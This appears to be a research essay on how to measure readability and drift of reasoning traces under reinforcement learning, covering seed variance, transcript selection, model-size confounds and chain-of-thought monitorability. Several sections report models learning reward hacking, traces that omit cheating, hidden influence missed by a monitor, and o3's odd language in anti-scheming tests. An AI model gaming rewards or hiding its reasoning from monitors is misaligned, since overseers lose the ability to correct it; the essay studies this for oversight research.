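Repeating the test does reduce this kind of noise. The scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, which falls to about 1.5 for the average of ten runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Some published gains disappeared under their standard conditions. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but one of their models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared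 with 28.7% for the model it started from.

Variation between training runs is sometimes small. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.44 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The paper distinguishes this from the uncertainty caused by the choice of problems. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs had benchmark averages of 49.5% to 50.2%, but their scores on AIME 2024 alone ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%, so averaging over benchmarks accounts for some of the apparent stability.

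Variation between runs is much larger elsewhere. Scores across the three runs in *Never Stop Thinking* had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, depending on the test. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compares a new method with GRPO over five data seeds. On AIME 2024, the new method's advantage ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points, even though each model attempted every problem 32 times.

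The seed can also determine which method seems better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, using 256 attempts per problem. The variant's single-attempt accuracy was 1.0 point higher with one seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 2.3 to 4.4 points higher for the variant across all three seeds. The paper's main experiment uses the seed with the largest gap, so readers who skip the appendix will overestimate a real advantage.

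Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained models with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether answers were correct. They trained one checkpoint 16 times on a fixed set of answers written by an earlier checkpoint. The best run went from 13.5% accuracy to 80%, but the average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. When the model trained on its own answers instead, the best run reached only 57%, but the average gain was 13.7 points. Comparing best runs rather than averages would therefore reverse which source of answers looks better.

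Random rewards probably make the outcome depend more on luck than ordinary training does. These figures are also all for accuracy, and readability could vary more or less than accuracy between runs. Until someone has measured that variation for a given training setup, a small change in readability in one run is weak evidence about what the setup does.

Even two runs can help separate a shared trend from an accident. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy fell late in the run for only one seed, but the share of responses in the required format fell for both, from 98.7% to 93.1% and from 98.1% to 93.3%. The decline in format is therefore more credible, though two runs are still very few.

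### The argument over o3's transcripts

The public argument over o3's odd language was partly about selection. 1a3orn thought outsiders were seeing extremely selected excerpts, perhaps the strangest one in a thousand. Excerpts alone can't show how common the odd language is. If one trace in 1,000 is strange, someone who searches 10,000 will find about ten, enough for a paper or a blog post, but a model that always writes strangely could produce the same ten.

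Another commenter replied by citing word frequencies. In the tests Apollo Research ran with OpenAI for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in web text. In the metagaming study, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens.

The second figure is easier to interpret. If the traces in that test were equally long and only one in 1,000 contained "Redwood", the word would have to make up 35% of that trace to produce the reported average. It is far more likely that many traces contained it. 1a3orn accepted the correction and agreed that the weird words were very common.

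The "overshadow" figure is more dramatic but harder to use, because it depends on how rare the word is on the web. At 60,000 times its web rate, the word would appear 6 times per 1,000 words if web text contains it once in 10 million words, but only 0.06 times per 1,000 if web text contains it once in a billion. At the lower rate, a reader might go through several long traces without seeing it. Both published figures are maximums ("up to"), so typical rates are lower.

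People also chose which words to count after noticing them in transcripts. Among tens of thousands of words, some will look overused by chance, though chance is a poor explanation for overuse by a factor of 60,000. For subtler changes, researchers should pick the words from one half of the transcripts and count them in the other half.

1a3orn still had a narrower objection, that someone chooses which passages outsiders read. A stray "overshadow" can seem to have a hidden meaning in a scenario about deceiving an overseer, when it would look like filler in a grade-school mathematics problem. Schoen pointed to the higher rates on GPQA in reply, and said that the paper almost always paired its chosen examples with randomly selected ones.

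This answers the suspicion about how common the words are and about that paper's examples, and I think 1a3orn was wrong about the rate. But a word rate doesn't measure how much harder the traces are to follow. Excerpts that circulate without random ones for comparison are still poor evidence of that, so I think 1a3orn was right to be careful about them.

Readable excerpts need the same caution. One participant noted that two published GPT-5.2 traces contained none of o3's weird words, but said two were too few to read much into. If 78% of traces contained such words, two random traces would both lack them about 5% of the time. 1a3orn had also read hundreds of traces from several open models without finding any that seemed naturally unintelligible. Finding none in 300 random traces from a single model would suggest a true rate below about 1%. That would be much stronger evidence, but only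 for the kinds of questions the reader had asked.

### Choices to fix in advance

Researchers should write down the checkpoint schedule before they score anything. They could choose a checkpoint every 50 steps, or every billion generated tokens, and define which ones count as early and which as late. They can add more checkpoints around a surprising result if they label those as exploratory. They should also decide in advance how many seeds to run and what to do if a run collapses. If they abandon a run, they should publish its scores up to that point and the reason for stopping.

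Researchers can publish 20 randomly drawn transcripts from each checkpoint alongside any they chose by hand. A random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 10% of transcripts, but only an 18% chance if the problem affects 1%. Showing rare problems therefore still requires hand-picked excerpts, each with an estimate of how often something similar occurs.

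The confidence interval should treat each run as one observation. Suppose readability changes by −0.05, −0.02 and +0.01 in three runs between the early and late checkpoints. The average change is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.03. With only three runs, the 95% interval extends from about −0.095 to +0.055, regardless of how many traces come from each run. With the same average and spread, ten runs would give an interval from −0.041 to +0.001, and at least twelve would be needed to exclude zero. A team with only one run can still report its trend accurately, with an interval calculated from the traces, as long as it presents the result as a description of that run.

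## Differences in base model and model size

A trend that holds across a dozen seeds of one model may be absent in another model. Reinforcement learning can only reward text that a model already produces, so its effects depend on what the base model can do. Developers often train the large and small models of one family by different methods, so a comparison of sizes also reflects the difference in method.

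### Why the same dose acts differently

A base model can fail a test even though it can solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller gave three base models GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After answering a question, the models invented another, answered that too, and continued until they reached the length limit. The grading program graded the last answer in each response, so a model could solve the original problem and still get no credit.

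The researchers therefore also counted the responses in which the first answer was right. The two counts do not overlap, so their sum estimates how many problems each model could already solve:

| Model | Last answer right | First answer right | Sum | After reinforcement learning | Share of gain available from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 2% | 6% | 8% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma, 1B | 1% | 2% | 3% | 12% | 18% |
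| Qwen, 1.5B | 20% | 41% | 61% | 79% | 69% |

Qwen could achieve about two thirds of its gain just by learning to stop after its first answer, which need not change the wording of the trace. Sullivan and Koller call this behaviour sharpening, because training makes the model do more often what it could already do. Llama and Gemma had to find most of their correct solutions during training.

Weak models also learn less from each step, because they more often fail every attempt at a problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a model fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time. This falls to 27% with a 2% chance and almost never happens with a 20% chance. The same number of early steps would therefore give Qwen far more learning signal than Gemma.

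Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, observed both kinds of change within a single model. They trained small models on records of human chess games, then on example reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move, and the correct move became the most probable only during reinforcement learning.

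The same researchers also isolated the effect of pretraining in a language model. They took copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model after different amounts of pretraining, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each copy the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Copies with more pretraining reached higher accuracy and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Two base models of the same size and design can therefore respond differently to the same reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy, but a researcher could score the readability of traces from a series like this, where only the pretraining differs.

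### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Sullivan and Koller suspected that drift is a side effect of finding new behaviour. To test this, they trained each of their three base models on GSM8K separately with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They searched for the best settings for each model and method, then repeated the best run with five seeds, for 30 runs in all. They kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy on 128 held-out problems.

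To score readability, they used the prefix test described earlier, in which three small models, the readers, guessed each trace's answer from ten prefixes covering 0% to 90% of it. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers then plotted the score for reinforcement learning minus the score for fine-tuning at each cut, and summarised each plot by the area under it:

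| Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Matched on accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

A negative number means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. The second row compares checkpoints of similar accuracy, so that a difference in skill is not mistaken for a difference in readability. Fine-tuning had produced more accurate models than reinforcement learning for Llama (32% against 23%) and Gemma (24% against 12%), so the researchers went back to fine-tuned checkpoints that were about as accurate as the reinforcement-learned ones. For Qwen, reinforcement learning had produced the more accurate model (79% against 63%), so they chose a less accurate checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run. The readability gaps hardly changed, so accuracy does not explain them.

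The drift was mild. In one question, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. Llama's trace after reinforcement learning contains the calculation "2 - 25 = 23", which is backwards but leads to the right answer. In another, the trace calls the cost of grooming a dog the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of the traces from these small models are as illegible as some from frontier models.

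Sullivan and Koller explain the difference between models by what each had to learn. Qwen mostly needed to learn to stop writing, so its language stayed the same, whereas Llama and Gemma had to discover new reasoning and picked up new language habits as they did. This fits the results, but three models are a weak test of it. Gemma could solve the fewest problems at the start, yet its gap is smaller than Llama's. They attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy, which gave it little learning signal. That is plausible, but a small gap could then be evidence either that a task was too familiar or that it was too hard, and together the two explanations could fit almost any ranking of models.

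Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining data. A stronger test would start from the same base model and vary how new the task is to the model. For example, one copy of Llama could get extra pretraining on mathematics before both copies went through the same reinforcement learning. If the copy with extra pretraining drifted less, that would be much better evidence for the explanation.

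### Limits of the comparison

Sullivan and Koller scored the untrained models for accuracy but not for readability, so there is no baseline for the readability gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Suppose readers can guess the answer from 60% of traces after reinforcement learning and from 70% after fine-tuning. If the figure for the untrained model was 70%, reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow. If it was 60%, reinforcement learning didn't affect readability and fine-tuning made the traces clearer.

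Fine-tuning may well have improved readability. The fine-tuned models learned to imitate human-written solutions, and the readers had probably seen many solutions in a similar style during training. Scoring the untrained models with the same readers, after cutting each response at its first answer, would show how much of the gap comes from each method.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the summary does not give the unit of the horizontal axis. If the axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Llama's area of −0.24 means an average gap of about 27 percentage points. If each of the ten cuts counts as one unit, the average gap is under 3 points. The smaller figure is more likely, because on the 0-to-0.9 axis Qwen's area of 0.56 in a related test would mean an average gap of 62 points. That is implausible, since the earliest cuts contain too little text for any reader to guess the answer.

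That related test replaced the readers with the other four models trained by the same method from the same base model. At best performance, the areas were −0.17 for Llama, −0.09 for Gemma and 0.56 for Qwen. At matched performance, they were −0.15, −0.14 and 0.39. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each reinforcement learning run of Llama and Gemma changed the model in a different way. If so, a model trained the same way from another seed might be a poor monitor.

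But each model read only traces from models trained the same way, with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. A low score could therefore come from odd language in the traces or from a reader that is bad at continuing any partial solution. Having every model read traces from both methods would separate these explanations.

The experiment compares two methods at one checkpoint each, so it doesn't show how readability changes with the amount of reinforcement learning. The amount of training could also differ between models. The search covered one or two passes through the data and 64 or 128 attempts per question, so the best run for one model could have generated four times as many traces as the best run for another. Scoring checkpoints at regular intervals along the 15 reinforcement learning runs would show how readability changes during training.

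### What the theorems prove

The same paper contains three theorems about drift, which Sullivan and Koller define as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output. Theorem 1 states that outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. The proof treats any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls as a training run. Sullivan and Koller construct such a sequence by blending the starting model with an imaginary model that always writes the least human-like trace possible and then gives the right answer. As the imaginary model's share grows towards 100%, the reward never drops and the drift increases without limit.

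The proof shows that such a sequence exists. It does not involve the training algorithm or the number of steps, so it gives no way to predict how fast a real run will drift, or whether it will drift at all. Theorem 2 puts a finite limit on how far fine-tuning can move a model from human language, because the model keeps fitting a fixed set of examples. That limit may be high, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuning run could still drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

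Theorem 3 is the most worrying for overseers. For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers will have to accept more and more drift to keep advancing the frontier with this kind of training.

However, a model can have high drift in this sense and still be readable. If people write a clear trace for some problem 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, while a model writes the clear one only 0.1% of the time, the model's drift is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999), or about 5.9. Overseers would struggle to read that model. But on a hard problem that people get right only 10% of the time, always writing in clear English, a model that copies the correct human solution 99.9% of the time has the same drift, and overseers would have no trouble reading it.

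Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in Theorem 3 can lie entirely in the answers, with the traces unchanged. They argue that this is still language drift. If people always reason their way to the wrong answer, and a model writes the same reasoning but then gives the right answer, its words must now mean something else. That argument works only for problems that people never solve. If some people reason correctly, the model can earn more reward by writing traces like theirs more often.

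In the chess study, Shen and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of one model's move choices fell by 49%, from 1.370 to 0.705, while the entropy of the tokens in its traces fell by only 8%. At least in that model, training narrowed the choice of moves much more than the choice of what to write beforehand.

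Experiments are needed to measure how much reward a developer would lose by limiting drift. Sullivan and Koller state that their theorems do not determine how steep this trade-off is, and they have not yet tested Theorem 3 experimentally.

### The OLMo and GPT-OSS checkpoints

Two series of checkpoints from different base models show how much results can differ under similar training. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) asked models to write a program with whichever software library seemed best. They then repeated the request with a passing remark against the library the model had chosen, such as a concern about how its maintainers treat volunteers. If the model switched libraries, a monitor based on GPT-5 read the trace and judged whether the remark had influenced the switch. The detection rate is the share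 of switches in which the monitor found this influence, so it measures monitorability rather than readability.

The last column below multiplies the share of tests with a switch by the share of switches that the monitor missed:

| Checkpoint | Switched library | Detection rate | Missed switches, share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, before training | 41% | 75% | 10% |
| Step 20 | 28% | 75% | 7% |
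| Step 100 | 28% | 42% | 16% |
| Step 480 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Step 1,000 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| Step 1,200 | 22% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, before training | 77% | 88% | 9% |
| Step 200 | 64% | 93% | 4% |
| Step 350 | 68% | 94% | 4% |
| Step 400 | 59% | 92% | 5% |

OLMo's detection rate fell by 50 percentage points, while GPT-OSS's stayed near 90%. The longer OLMo run cannot fully explain this difference, because OLMo's rate had already dropped to 42% by step 100.

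OLMo's rate fell mostly because switches that the monitor could catch became much rarer. Caught switches fell from 31% of all tests to about 6%, while missed switches rose from 10% to 17%. Training may have made OLMo less willing to act on remarks that it discusses openly, which is a selection effect. Hidden influence increased much less than the fall in the rate suggests.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland call the OLMo trend suggestive because the samples are small. The benchmark has 8 coding tasks and 11 remarks. If each checkpoint got every combination once, there were at most 88 tests per checkpoint, and only about 19 switches at step 1,200. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain a drop from 75% to 25%, but it could easily explain the rise from 42% to 50% between steps 100 and 480. Each series may also reflect the quirks of a single run.

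The models also had very different training histories. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) created the checkpoints for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. They trained the models on coding problems whose tests had loopholes, so that a program could pass by quitting before the tests ran, for instance. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training as reasoning models, so they had already had reinforcement learning at step 0. The OLMo models started from an earlier stage of training.

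The two families also sometimes learned different things from this training. When the prompt described the loopholes, all the models learned to cheat. When the only information about the loopholes came from earlier fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents, both sizes of OLMo learned to cheat, but neither size of GPT-OSS did. Duzan and Cooper Stickland do not specify which version of the training produced their checkpoints. If it was the one with synthetic documents, GPT-OSS may have stayed monitorable because the training barely changed its behaviour.

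Training settings could matter too. Golechha and colleagues compared two OLMo 7B runs that differed only in the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both learned to cheat at similar rates, but the run with the higher penalty produced substantially more traces that did not match the model's behaviour, for example because they never mentioned the cheating. The researchers do not claim a general effect from this one pair of runs.

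Duzan and Cooper Stickland add that learning to cheat on coding tests may have little to do with being swayed by a passing remark, and they present the results as an illustration. The comparison shows that a trend in one model need not appear in another. The base model may not explain the difference, because the models also differed in size, earlier training and possibly how well the new training worked.

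### Small models that learned from large ones

Developers often use reinforcement learning from the start only on the largest models in a family, then train the smaller ones to imitate them, which is called distillation. A distilled model can write like its teacher without any reinforcement learning of its own, so comparing sizes within a family may not show whether larger models drift more.

The R1 family is the clearest case of models that differ in both base model and size. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-AI made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing models on text from R1, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen versions. The distilled models include four based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and one based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

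Even the distilled models differ in base model as well as size. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Qwen2.5-Math, a line with extra training in mathematics, as the base for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions. It also lists a Qwen2.5-Math base for the 14-billion version, but this looks like a mistake, because Qwen did not release a mathematics model of that size. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters therefore also changes the base from a mathematics model to a general one.

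Jose's 2025 paper gave R1 an average unreadability score of 4.30 and its distilled models about 3.3. These scores cannot show whether smaller models write more clearly, because the distilled models were also trained differently and R1's score came from the faulty host.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a similar split. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists six distilled models: five dense ones with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Each model first learned to imitate text from larger ones. It then wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. A comparison of the 4-billion and 32-billion models is therefore between a distilled model and one of its possible teachers.

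Distillation also affects studies that begin with a small model. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled R1 model, both of which had learned reasoning from larger models before reinforcement learning began. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning schedule to 7- and 14-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. This removes one confound, but both models started with R1's style.

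Even if models of every size get the same reinforcement learning after distillation, their readability may not be comparable. For the Qwen3-VL models, which also process images, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering the training questions separately for each model. The developers sampled 16 responses to each question and removed questions with a success rate above 90%. A question that a small model solves 70% of the time and a large one solves 95% of the time could therefore remain only in the small model's training data. The large model would then train on harder questions, and a difference in readability might come from the questions rather than from model size.

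Researchers can hold model size fixed and vary the training method. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Comparing the readability of the two models' traces would show how much the method matters, although the distilled model's traces would also reflect the choices DeepSeek-AI made to keep R1 readable.

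### Three ways to match sizes

Even when models of two sizes get the same kind of training, a researcher has to decide whether to match their checkpoints by training steps, compute or reward.

For compute, Shen and colleagues use a simple estimate. Writing a token takes about 2 calculations per parameter, checking its probability under a reference model takes another 2, and learning from it takes 6:

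reinforcement learning compute ≈ 10 × parameters × tokens

Without a reference model, the factor of 10 becomes 8. For models like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token. If traces are the same length, a step takes ten times as much compute for a 10-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter one, so 1,000 steps of the small model take as much compute as 100 steps of the large one.

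Here are invented results for two such models, with higher scores for less readable text:

| Model | Step 100 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: accuracy | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 1B: unreadability | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10B: accuracy | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 10B: unreadability | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A large and a small model can be correctly compared at equal steps, equal compute or equal accuracy, but each comparison tests something different, and the results differ. After 1,000 steps each, the large model is harder to read, with a score of 3.2 against the small model's 2.5 (higher is harder). At equal compute, the large model's step-100 checkpoint is easier to read than the small model's step-1,000 checkpoint, with a score of 2.1 against 2.5. At an equal accuracy of 50%, the two models have the same score.

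Matching models by training steps shows what happens when a developer applies an existing schedule to a bigger model, but the models may differ greatly in skill. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for three models trained with roughly 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.3%, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0%, and R1-Zero, with some 660 billion parameters, scored 77.9%. If R1-Zero's traces were the hardest to read, the cause could be its size, its different base model or the harder problems it had learned to solve.

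Matching by compute suits a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know which size would give more readable traces. The number of steps each model gets also depends on trace length, so if the large model in the example wrote traces twice as long, the same budget would cover only 50 steps. An overseer who needs a model with a certain level of ability should match by reward instead, as Sullivan and Koller did when they compared training methods at equal accuracy.

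Matching models by reward, though, can confound the effect of size with that of the amount of reinforcement learning. A large model may start with the accuracy that a small one reaches only after 1,000 steps, so the comparison would be between a model with no reinforcement learning and one with a great deal. Reporting steps, compute and accuracy at every checkpoint for each model lets readers make whichever comparison they need.

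### A controlled pair at small scale

Shen and colleagues came close to a clean comparison of model sizes. They trained two chess models, of about 20 and 50 million parameters, with the same type of architecture and matched pretraining compute. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning recipe, with 256 puzzles per step and 8 attempts at each puzzle.

The traces consist of chess moves, not prose. Each trace lists several possible continuations of the game, so a program can rebuild it as a tree of the moves the model considered. Researchers can then measure changes in the reasoning exactly, without a judge model whose accuracy might vary with the trace's length or style.

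During reinforcement learning, both models' traces came to include more alternatives at each point, while the longest line of play stayed about the same length. The moves improved, and the traces became more likely to include the correct one. The smaller model in particular proposed more distinct candidate moves as training went on.

The traces also became less orderly. The models had learned from examples that finish exploring one branch before moving to the next, but over time they returned more often to branches they had already considered. This is the closest the study comes to measuring readability. A person might find such a trace harder to follow even though every move is still valid notation, but Shen and colleagues did not test this with readers.

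The two models had the same pretraining compute but different amounts of data. Pretraining takes about 6 calculations per parameter per token, and the larger model has 2.3 times as many parameters, so the smaller one must have been trained on about 2.3 times as many tokens. This matters because the same study found that the amount of pretraining data predicts how fast a model improves during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84, and that size has a weaker effect. A third model, with 50 million parameters and as much data as the smaller one, would separate the effects of data and size.

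The structural comparison also uses only one run of each size. Both models were first trained to imitate example traces generated by the same 200-million-parameter model. This controls well for style, but it prevents the experiment from showing how each size would reason without that shared starting point.

Small models make such controls practical. Training the 50-million-parameter model for 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 GPU-hours, so ten seeds at that size would take about 1,600, less than a sixtieth of what DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. A readability study would need models large enough to reason in prose, such as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 that Shen and colleagues trained on mathematics. Adding a second model size pretrained on the same data, and scoring both models' traces before reinforcement learning begins, would provide the comparison that existing model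 families lack.
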